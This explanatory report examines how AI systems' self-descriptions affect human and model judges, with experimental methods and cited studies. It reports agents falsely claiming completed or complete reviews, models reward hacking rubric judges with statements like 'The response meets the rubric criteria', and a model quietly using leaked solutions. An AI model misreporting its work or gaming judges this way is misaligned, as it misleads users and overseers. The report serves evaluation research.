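# How AI systems' descriptions of their own virtues affect human and model judges

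## What counts as an AI system describing its own virtues?

A *self-description* is any statement in which an AI system characterises itself, its answer or its work. Chatbots, coding agents and other AI systems often include such statements in their output. A chatbot answering a medical question may say that it cares about the user, and a coding agent may end its report by saying that everything now works. The people who rate AI output read these statements, and so do the AI systems that now do much of the rating. The question is whether the statements raise the ratings when the work is no better.

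An example shows the main kinds. HealthBench is a collection of medical conversations for testing AI systems, and Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, reprint one of its questions: a user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone, and the user wants to know how to fix their posture. A short, plain answer might run:

> Hold the phone at eye level and keep your shoulders back. A warm pack and some slow neck stretches will ease the ache.

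Each row of the table adds one sentence to that answer.

| Kind of self-description | Sentence added |
|---|---|
| *Virtue claim*: about character, such as honesty or care | "I care about your health, and I will always be honest with you." |
| *Competence claim*: about skill, expertise or the quality of the answer | "I know posture problems inside out, and this is an excellent plan." |
| *Compliance claim*: that the response meets the instructions or the grading criteria | "This answer covers everything you asked for." |
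| *Completion claim*: that the system has done or checked a piece of work | "I have checked each step against current physiotherapy guidelines." |

The advice is the same in all five versions. None of the added sentences helps with the neck, though the last one, if true, would be a reason to trust the advice.

Real systems produce sentences much like these. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) draws on 50 published sources of chatbot output, most of them from 2022 to 2024. Its examples include "I'm also empathetic, non-judgemental, and impartial", from Inflection's chatbot Pi, and "I am a leading expert in time and clocks", from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Some of the self-descriptions are not boasts, such as "My previous response was an error on my part". The narrower term *self-praise* means a favourable self-description that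 gives no supporting evidence. Calling a sentence a virtue claim doesn't settle whether the system has any character to describe.

### Checkable and uncheckable statements

"I ran 12 tests and 11 passed" reflects fairly well on whoever wrote it, but a reader can check it against the test log. There is no such record for "I care about getting this right", and nothing that happens afterwards would contradict it, since a writer can care and still get the answer wrong.

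Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, use the word "claim" only for a checkable statement in an agent's report on its work. An *agent* is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. In one of their cases, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit, but its claim about the effect was false. The new code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

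Yang and colleagues separate claims that the records contradict from claims that merely go further than the records support, as when an agent tests one case and reports that all cases work. They could not settle 56 of the 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then taken back or corrected, because the records did not show what state the work had been in.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, apply a similar test to agents that review files. An agent "overclaims" when it claims in its final response an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its own transcript contradicts, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying the test doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work. An agent that reads only half the files and says so has described itself accurately,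 but if it doesn't mention the unread files, it has misled its user without describing itself, which falls outside the subject of this report.

The other kinds of claim differ in how easily anyone could check them. Compliance claims are the easiest because the judge can see both the instructions and the answer, so a careful judge learns nothing from the claim itself. Checking a claim of expertise, such as "I know posture problems inside out", would take a test over many questions. A promise of honesty is harder still to check, because one could compare it with the system's conduct over thousands of conversations but not with a single answer about a sore neck.

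The information available to the judge matters as much as the wording. Someone who has the log can check the sentence about 12 tests, but a judge that receives only the final message can't check it any more than it can check the sentence about caring, even though the sentence about tests looks much more like evidence.

### Confidence, authority, flattery and self-preference

Most experiments relevant to self-praise varied something other than self-praise, so the definition needs some care. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for twelve biases in AI judges and illustrates most of them with the same wrong answer, that 0.11 is larger than 0.9.

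Their example of *assertiveness* is "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." "Undoubtedly" expresses confidence in a claim about decimals and does not describe the speaker. "I am very good at decimals, and 0.11 is greater than 0.9" would be a competence claim. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because "I am certain that 0.11 is greater" does mention the speaker, and the taxonomy of anthropomorphic expressions classifies even a hedge like "might not" as self-assessment. There is still good reason to treat confidence separately, because a hedge changes what the answer asserts about the numbers, whereas self-praise does not.

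*Cited authority* means supporting an answer with an outside source. The example in Zhou and colleagues attributes the error to a book called *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, volume 4. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses separate test materials for authority and confidence. For authority, the wrong answer gains a reference to an expert (a Smith at MIT) and the right answer is left unchanged. For confidence, the wrong answer opens with wording like "It is definitively established that" and the right one with "It is possible that". Neither version describes the system that wrote the answer, so a judge swayed by one is responding to a name or a tone rather than to a system's description of itself.

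Flattery praises the user, whereas self-praise is about the system or its response. Zhou and colleagues group flattery with agreement under *sycophancy*. In their example, the user believes that 0.11 is larger, and the response is "You are absolutely correct." Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, separated flattery from self-praise in the scoring rules it used to train its language model Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), one rule bars responses from opening with compliments to the user or the question. Another targets any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request, but exempts plain description of the content. The second rule would presumably allow "Below are three stretches" but not "These three stretches are exactly what you need."

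A warm tone can also suggest a virtue without describing it. The taxonomy records a companion chatbot saying "That can be really tough", which conveys sympathy but does not state that the chatbot is sympathetic.

None of the twelve biases in Zhou and colleagues' list covers statements that a response makes about itself, so results on assertiveness or authority apply to self-praise only by analogy. The analogy may be good, since assertiveness, authority and self-praise all add credibility without adding substance, but a judge could easily discount "I am an expert" and still be swayed by "undoubtedly".

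*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own model's outputs, whether or not they contain any self-description. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' votes for their own inferior answers with their votes for similarly inferior answers from other models, and found that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference in blind tests after controlling for quality and for the judges' severity. The label "your own selection" raised scores regardless of who had made the selection, but the experimenters wrote that label, so it is not a self-description either.

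### Who judges, and what the verdict decides

Human raters usually see one answer and score it, or see two side by side and pick the better. LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks systems by its users' blind votes. Kimi K2 ranked fifth in July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers also use a *model judge*, a language model that scores, compares or accepts the output of an AI system. Kimi K2 had a win rate of 54.5% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that uses a model judge.

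Human and model judges are not interchangeable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares their ratings of how wordy responses were. Model judges' ratings correlated with actual length at 0.87, while human ratings correlated at 0.44. A result found with one kind of judge therefore needs to be tested again with the other.

Some model judges write out their reasoning and a verdict. A *reward model* instead gives any new answer a single number, without an explanation. It is a language model that developers have trained on preference data, typically pairs of answers with a record of which one people preferred.

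Many model judges now work from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria against which the judge marks a response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) asks four things of a good one. It should rest on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality (common mistakes included), give more weight to what matters more, and consist of items that a judge can assess one at a time. The rubric for the neck question includes these three criteria:

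- plus 9 for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture
- plus 6 for limiting texting time and encouraging calls instead
- minus 5 for failing to advise professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse

The judge marks each criterion yes or no. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria marked yes, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If those three criteria were the whole rubric, the plain answer at the start of this section would gain 9 points, miss the 6 and lose 5 to the penalty, for a score of (9 − 5) / (9 + 6), or about 0.27.

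Adding "This answer covers everything you asked for" should leave the score at 0.27. A judge that took the sentence as evidence might instead grant the 6 points and waive the penalty, which would raise the score to 1.0 with the advice unchanged. Something similar happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where a model in training got full marks for a physics answer that lacked the required derivation but ended "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge returned only true or false for each criterion, so its output didn't show why the answer got full marks.

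The consequences of a mistaken verdict depend on how the verdict is used. On a benchmark, a mistaken verdict misstates how good a system is, and a company choosing between two systems may buy the worse one. In day-to-day work, the verdict is often a decision to accept the work. A developer reads a coding agent's report to decide what to review, and a later agent may build on the same report without checking the work itself. Approving work that is wrong or unfinished is a *false acceptance*.

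Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models, through *reinforcement learning*. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production systems whose developers report using rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data. In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several responses to the same prompt. A reward model or a model judge scores each one, and an algorithm then adjusts the trained model's parameters so that responses scoring above the group's average become more likely and the rest less likely. This repeats over many prompts; Wang and colleagues' science training set alone had 28,918. Developers typically add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

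Each response gets one score for the whole text, which does not show how much each sentence contributed. If responses that contain self-praise score even slightly higher on average, training makes the self-praise more likely, along with everything else in those responses. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having a concept of persuasion. Gaining a higher score through features that the score was not meant to reward is called *reward hacking*. One example in Shan and Shao is a model that learns to write "I have ensured safety" without carrying out the reasoning that would ensure it.

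## How can one tell that the self-description, and not the quality of the work, moved the rating?

If answers containing self-praise score higher on average than answers without it, judges may like self-praise, or better or longer answers may happen to contain more of it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for reward models. If the negative reviews in a test set also have more typos, the difference in average score between negative and positive reviews reflects the effect of typos as well as sentiment. That difference can be large even when the reward model ignores sentiment.

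*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) faced the same difficulty with AI verifiers that check agents' answers, although it varied the wording of a tool's output rather than an agent's self-description. When the answer stayed fixed and only that wording changed, any change in the verdict had to come from the wording. Acceptance rates for the answers that agents actually wrote could not isolate the wording's effect on the verifier, because different wordings also led agents to write different answers.

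### Changing one sentence

The cleanest experiment therefore holds the answer fixed:

1. Collect answers already marked right or wrong by a reliable method.
2. Make two copies of each. Add a self-description to one copy and, in the same place, a neutral sentence of equal length to the other.
3. Give the copies to the judge separately and in random order. If the judge compares answers side by side, show each pair in both orders.
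4. Subtract the neutral copy's rating from the other copy's rating, and average the differences.

For the answer about neck pain, the self-description could be "This answer covers everything you asked for" and the neutral sentence "Many people read messages on their phones". Both have seven words, and neither adds any advice. Writing J for the judge's rating, the effect is

> mean of [ J(answer + self-description) − J(answer + neutral sentence) ]

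J can be a score, or it can be 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, in which case the effect is a change in the acceptance rate.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Subtracting one copy's score from the other's cancels the true quality, which is the same in both, and the noise averages out over many answers. This leaves the bias from the self-description minus any bias from the neutral sentence.

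Added text can affect a judge even when it is irrelevant or only repeats the response. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), adding a statement of the skill being tested made responses 14% longer but barely changed an automated scorer's marks, while duplicating the whole response lowered them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave a judge a placebo, an irrelevant source document that matched the real one in task and length. The judge then flagged more text as faulty, and some of the extra flags landed on real errors by chance.

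A third version, the bare answer, is therefore worth adding. If the bare answer scores 7, the neutral copy 6 and the self-praising copy 7, the neutral sentence lowered the rating by a point and the self-praise left it unchanged. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) used three such versions to test coding agents' final messages.

A neutral control text can also be written in the first person, which helps to separate the effect of praising oneself from the effect of talking about oneself. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied customers' messages to AI systems that approve refunds and insurance claims. Its control was a note in which the customer describes filling in the form at the kitchen table. The note is about the writer but gives no reason to approve the claim.

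### Why right and wrong answers need separate results

A judge that becomes more generous makes more mistakes on wrong answers and fewer on right ones, so averaging the two error rates can hide the change.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) shows the reverse case, in which expressing doubt lowers the rating. It added expressions of confidence or doubt to fixed answers, so it tested assertiveness rather than self-praise. When Llama-3-8B judged GPT-4's answers, expressions of doubt cut its accuracy on right answers from 95.0% to 47.8% and raised its accuracy on wrong answers from 46.8% to 87.2%. The judge had become more likely to mark any hesitant answer as wrong, rather than better at spotting errors.

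How often a judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones together describe it better than a single accuracy figure. The first rate minus the second is the judge's discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's index. A judge that accepts everything has a discrimination of zero, however many of the answers are right. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) validated a system that judged whether citations were real. The system agreed with hand-checked labels 96% of the time, but that figure could not rule out that it simply called every citation real.

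### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A model judge sees 200 wrong answers and 200 right ones, each in two copies.

| | Neutral sentence | Self-praise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 of 200 (20%) | 58 of 200 (29%) | +9 points |
| Right answers accepted | 160 of 200 (80%) | 162 of 200 (81%) | +1 point |
| Discrimination | 60 points | 52 points | −8 points |

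Self-praise raises false acceptance from 20% to 29% but barely changes how often right answers are accepted. On a benchmark where 90% of the answers were right, overall accuracy would be 80% with the neutral sentence and also 80% with self-praise (0.9 × 81% + 0.1 × 71%).

Chance alone would rarely produce the nine-point rise. Among the wrong answers, 24 verdicts flip from rejection to acceptance and 6 flip the other way, for a net gain of 18. The other 170 verdicts are the same for both copies, so they give no information about the direction of the effect. If self-praise made no difference, each of the 30 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 6 would have a probability of about 0.0014 (exact McNemar's test). A 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from roughly 4 to 14 points.

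Treating the copies as two unrelated groups of 200 instead of as pairs would give a much weaker result, with a probability of about 0.04. For the right answers, a net gain of two acceptances could be due to chance, no matter how many verdicts flipped.

The 6 flips back need not mean that self-praise counted against the work. A model judge can return different verdicts on the same text, and *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) acknowledges that it did not measure this random flipping because it made only one call per item. Judging the neutral copy twice would measure it. Random flips make an estimate less precise without biasing it, but they inflate any measure that counts flips in only one direction. In this example, such a measure would attribute 24 flips among 160 correct rejections, or 15%, to self-praise, and it would be above zero even for a judge that flipped purely at random.

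The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which they are not if the 200 wrong answers come from ten questions. Yao and colleagues had 130 requests that the judge should have denied, but these fell under only 10 policies. They estimated uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which recomputes the result many times on random resamples of the data. Six of their comparisons between two ways of sending the same claim were significant when they resampled single requests, but one of the six was no longer significant when they resampled whole policies.

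### Other things that could move the rating

The neutral sentence controls for length, but tone is harder to control for. "This is an excellent plan" is self-praise, but it is also cheerful and confident. Another version could keep that tone but praise something other than the plan, as in "Walking is an excellent habit". If that sentence raises the score by the same amount, the judge is responding to the tone rather than the self-praise.

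When the judge sees both copies at once, their order matters. The right verdict is then a tie, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures departures from a tie with a score between −1 and 1, calculated as the share of verdicts for the version with the suspect feature minus the share for the other. In its formatting test, the formatted answer always came first. Unless the judge also sees such pairs in reverse order, a preference for the first answer would look like a preference for formatting.

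Plain judging errors are easy to mistake for bias. Self-praise can't explain the 40 wrong answers accepted with the neutral sentence. In an extreme case from Roytburg and colleagues' work on self-preference, one Qwen2.5-7B judge on a reading test gave its own wrong answers 6.5 points less of its vote than other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Its own wrong answers still got an average of 30% of its vote, which would look like favoritism without that comparison.

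Sometimes a self-description deserves the higher score. A rubric for replying to a bereaved customer may award points for warmth, and "I care about getting this right for you" could fairly earn them. The experimenter can exclude such criteria and compare only the marks for content. If those marks still rise, the judge has misapplied the rubric. If only the warmth mark rises, the judge has followed the rubric, and any fault is in the rubric itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two failures. It describes a trained model that beat its starting version when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost to it when the same class of judges assessed overall quality without a rubric.

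A similar difficulty arises when the added sentence would be evidence if true. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias in the usual way, as systematically different scores for inputs that differ only in surface features irrelevant to meaning. That definition fits "this is an excellent plan" fairly well, but not "I ran 12 tests and 11 passed", which a judge without the log might reasonably treat as evidence. The experiment attaches the sentence to right and wrong answers alike, so in that setting it doesn't indicate which answers are right. Whether a judge should trust such sentences in ordinary use depends on how often they are true.

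The choice of rating scale can change the result too. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that nine model judges' average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale that ended at 1, which leaves self-praise little room to raise them. Scores and ranks can also lead to opposite conclusions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of self-preference in medicine, the judge Terra had the most negative self-preference of any judge in rubric points, yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. An experimenter who picks the measure after seeing the results could therefore choose whichever one supports the conclusion they prefer.

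### Rewriting and regrading

Inserting one sentence of self-praise into a response gives the clearest evidence that self-praise changes the rating, but the sentence can look tacked on. Real self-praise often runs through a response and fits its subject, so a judge may discount a stock sentence that would have been credible in a more natural place. Testing many sentences in several positions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

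Some experimenters instead have a language model rewrite the whole answer, as Zhou and colleagues did for assertiveness and cited authority. The result reads more naturally, but the rewriter may change other things. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews by changing whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. A typo-filled review that started with a vowel got a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing only those two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, even though the spelling also changed.

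Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT-4o changed the review back to start with a vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the reward was still −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, as it should. The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the feature under test. The first assumption is doubtful for self-praise. A model told to make an answer sound more caring may add a useful warning about numbness in the arm, and a model told to remove the caring language may delete it, so a second rewrite would not cancel the side effect.

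Deletion is often a better choice than insertion for responses that already contain self-praise. The experimenter replaces the self-praise with neutral text of the same length and leaves everything else alone. This measures the effect on responses that originally contained self-praise, whereas insertion measures it on responses that did not. Reber and colleagues warn that the two effects can differ substantially.

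Regrading keeps the response the same but changes the judge's instructions, for example by telling it to give no credit for claims of quality. It suits large collections of existing output. But a new instruction can make a judge stricter about everything. When Yao and colleagues told judges to treat whatever a customer wrote as unverified, Claude Haiku 5.5's approval rate (with reasoning off) fell from 86.2% to 76.7% on requests where official records confirmed the missing item. Regrading therefore needs a comparison group of answers without self-praise, and only the extra fall among self-praising answers can be attributed to the self-praise. Wang and colleagues regraded only responses that a keyword search had flagged for such language, so general strictness may explain part of the large drop they found for one trained model.

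Another form of regrading adds a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the trained model's responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant difference in leniency can't make the gap between the judges' scores grow, so a growing gap suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge. The gap doesn't show whether self-praise is the cause, and it may miss the effect of self-praise if both judges reward it.

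When nobody can edit the responses or repeat the grading, a regression can partly separate the effect of self-praise from that of quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied self-preference by predicting each model judge's score from human raters' scores of the same response and whether the judge had written it. The same regression could include a term for self-praise. But if self-praise sways the human raters as much as the model judge, the regression will show no effect.

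### Experiments with people

A model judge can rate both copies of an answer in separate calls without remembering the first, but a person who reads both will notice that one sentence differs. Each participant should therefore see only one copy of each answer, chosen at random. Some people rate more harshly than others, so everyone should get a mixture of self-praising and neutral copies. This design requires a larger study because differences between people add noise.

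Participants should not know the study's purpose until they have finished rating. Someone who realises the study is about boasting may deliberately rate boasts lower, or may give the ratings the experimenter seems to want. The researchers can truthfully describe the task as rating health advice, ask at the end what participants thought the study was about, and then explain it in full.

The choice of outcome measure also matters. If a chatbot writes "I am always honest" and people then rate it as more honest, they may only be repeating what they have just read. Researchers can learn more by having people accept or reject answers already known to be right or wrong, then checking whether they accept more wrong answers when the self-description is present.

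Careless reading can hide a real effect, because a self-description can't sway raters who don't read it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues mixed in deliberately damaged responses and removed raters who repeatedly missed the damage. They also compared their raters with a more experienced team on 210 responses. A study of self-praise should plant the faults in the advice, because asking raters about the self-description would reveal the study's purpose.

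## Are AI systems' self-descriptions accurate enough to deserve credit?

Self-praise might carry some information outside experiments that add it to right and wrong answers alike. If good answers contain self-praise more often than bad ones, a judge is right to rate self-praising answers slightly higher, and errs only by raising the rating more than Bayes' rule justifies.

Suppose that half of all answers are good, and that 60% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones praise themselves. Among 200 answers, 60 good ones and 50 bad ones then contain self-praise, so the probability that a self-praising answer is good is

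> (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 60 / 110 ≈ 55%

A fair judge should therefore move from 50% to about 55% on seeing self-praise, and down to about 44% on seeing none.

The judge should multiply the odds that the answer is good by the *likelihood ratio*, which here is 60% divided by 50%, or 1.2. Rates of 6% and 5% would justify the same change, because their ratio is also 1.2. If 60% of good answers but only 6% of bad ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 10 and the judge should be 91% confident that the answer is good.

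A claim can be accurate nearly every time without giving a judge any new information. If agents finish 98% of their tasks and end every report with "Done", the claim is right 98% of the time, but a judge who already knows the completion rate learns nothing from it because it appears in every report.

The ratio also has to hold among answers that otherwise look the same to the judge. Good answers may contain more self-praise only because they are longer and more thorough. If so, a judge who has already given credit for thoroughness would count it twice by also rewarding the praise.

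### Questionnaires about character

Virtue claims are hard to test one at a time, but researchers can test whether models that describe themselves as more cautious or helpful than other models really are. They usually do this by giving models a personality questionnaire written for people. People tend to choose answers that make them look good, a known weakness of these questionnaires that psychologists call *social desirability bias*.

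Models also show this bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, in which models shifted their answers toward the desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more questions. The shift depended on the model detecting that it was being evaluated, and it was larger in more capable models. Such a bias pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1 because careless and careful models give the same answer.

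Questions written for people may not fit the ways models differ, which could also explain the poor results. To rule this out, Juan Manuel Contreras, who wrote the 25-model study, created 300 new questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times, always in a new conversation. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness (roughly, being an engaged and adaptable assistant), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

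The same models then responded to 20 ordinary requests, five times each, which gave 2,500 samples of behavior. Three model judges rated all the samples on the five traits, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match between two measures, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model judges' ratings | Human and model judges' ratings |
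|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The average correlation between self-description and human ratings was .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Noisy human ratings would lower any correlation, but Contreras estimates that values between .55 and .78 were still possible.

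Guardedness is the strongest evidence against the accuracy of self-descriptions. People and model judges agreed more about which models were guarded than about any other trait, so there was a stable difference to describe, but the models' own descriptions did not match it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while human raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Self-descriptions were most accurate for verbosity (.40), but with only 25 models even that could be chance, and self-described verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

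Each model gave almost the same profile every time. But the models' rankings on the same characteristics were unrelated across two question formats, one that asked for agreement with a statement and one that described a situation and offered four possible responses. A model can describe itself very consistently within one format without being accurate.

On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated much more strongly with model judges' ratings (.53) than with human ratings (.18). This is thin evidence that models share a flattering idea of what a good assistant is like, and that model judges see it where people don't. The difference between the two correlations had a p-value of .04, from a single test with no correction for the study's other comparisons. One underlying trait could also drive all three measures. If so, the correlation between self-description and human ratings should be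 at least the product of the other two correlations, about .32. The observed .18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be chance.

Even if the difference is real, self-praise did not cause it, because the judges rated ordinary responses, not the questionnaire answers. But a developer who checked a model's self-descriptions only against model judges could be misled about responsiveness, because the model judges' ratings support those self-descriptions well, while human ratings of the same models support them very little.

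The study compares models with one another, so it can't show whether a given model makes stronger claims about itself when its answers are better. Someone judging a single answer needs to know this. Questionnaire responses may also differ from what a model writes about itself unprompted.

### Claims of a complete review

Claims about completed work can be tested more directly, because a log can show what the agent did. Smyth and colleagues gave agents five tasks that each required reviewing a set of files. One was to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, another was to vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and the other three were code reviews. Each model could take in all the material for a task at once. The instructions did not pressure the agents to exaggerate, and asked them to report how they had scoped their reviews.

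Under a lenient test, a file counted as covered if at least one line found nowhere else had reached the agent or one of its helpers. A model judge then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of covered files. It labeled each incomplete review a *false claim* if the agent said the review was complete, an *omission* if the agent didn't mention the gap, and an *admission* if the agent disclosed it.

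Twelve models produced 1,140 reviews, and 774 (67.9%) missed at least one file entirely. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% made a false claim, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it.

| Model | All files covered | Admission | Omission | False claim | Most that complete-review claims could be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
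| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 51% |
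| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 47% |

Each model has 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews and has 40. The last column applies Bayes' rule to the counts, on the generous assumption that every agent that covered all the files also claimed a complete review. On that assumption, the models together made 366 true claims and 409 false ones. Before reading the report, a judge should put the chance of a complete review at 32%. The claim raises that to at most 47%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so it deserves some credit, but a judge who always believed it would be wrong more often than right.

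The models mislead in quite different ways. Grok-4.6 made only eight false claims, so its explicit claims were the most credible of any model's, but it didn't mention the gap in 54 runs. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it, so a judge who had learned to interpret one model's reports would misinterpret the other's.

The claims were even less informative about how much the agent had read. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. More capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate work to helper agents. More reviews then covered every file, but half of the incomplete ones still came with a false claim.

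A judge may care more about whether the review was good than whether the claim was true, and the results on quality are more mixed. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that covered every file missed 32.4% of them, agents that made a false claim missed 58.2%, and agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%. The last figure is high partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find.

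On the same generous assumption as before, reviews that claimed to be complete would have missed 46% of the defects, and the other reviews 57%. So a judge who gave a little extra credit for the claim would be right, on average, about the quality of the review, even though most of the claims were false. But that judge would also penalise agents that reported their work honestly.

These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. A short job with two files would presumably produce far fewer false claims.

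### What developers measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, gives a much lower figure. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic searched episodes from the model's training for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks shared across models, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

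According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 misreported its work in about 0.20% of its training episodes, but in Smyth and colleagues' test it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic's classifier flagged only clear-cut cases and so probably missed many, and because the training episodes covered a wide range of tasks, most of which may have given the model less reason to skip tedious work. The low figure suggests that 39% is far from typical. It doesn't show that completion claims are informative, because that also depends on how often agents claim completion when they have finished the work.

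Given Anthropic's other measurements, a general claim of honesty looks nearly meaningless, because it would describe Mythos 5.1 fairly on one test and poorly on two others. In simulated conversations, the model falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models did. But on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure, it was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The drop came from prompts that asked for conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, which the model wrote while recognising in its reasoning that they were false. In coding tasks where the solution had been left in the files, it used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

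Models sometimes describe themselves unflatteringly. In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model often noted that it could not introspect reliably. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. This suggests that a confident tone is a doubtful guide to what the model "knows", although such assertiveness is different from self-praise.

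Honesty scores from simulated conversations are also uncertain because a model may report more carefully when it treats the situation as a test, which would make the scores too high. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings, which found that treating the situation as a test shaped a substantive choice in 35% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. Cheema points out that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior.

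### Does a caring tone go with better answers?

No comparable study has tested whether answers that contain "I care about you" are better than answers that don't. The nearest evidence concerns warmth of tone, which can suggest care without claiming it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten responses and compared each with the original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

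The warm versions were less accurate on all four, with error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. It was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, so the people most likely to value a caring reply were among those who got the least reliable ones.

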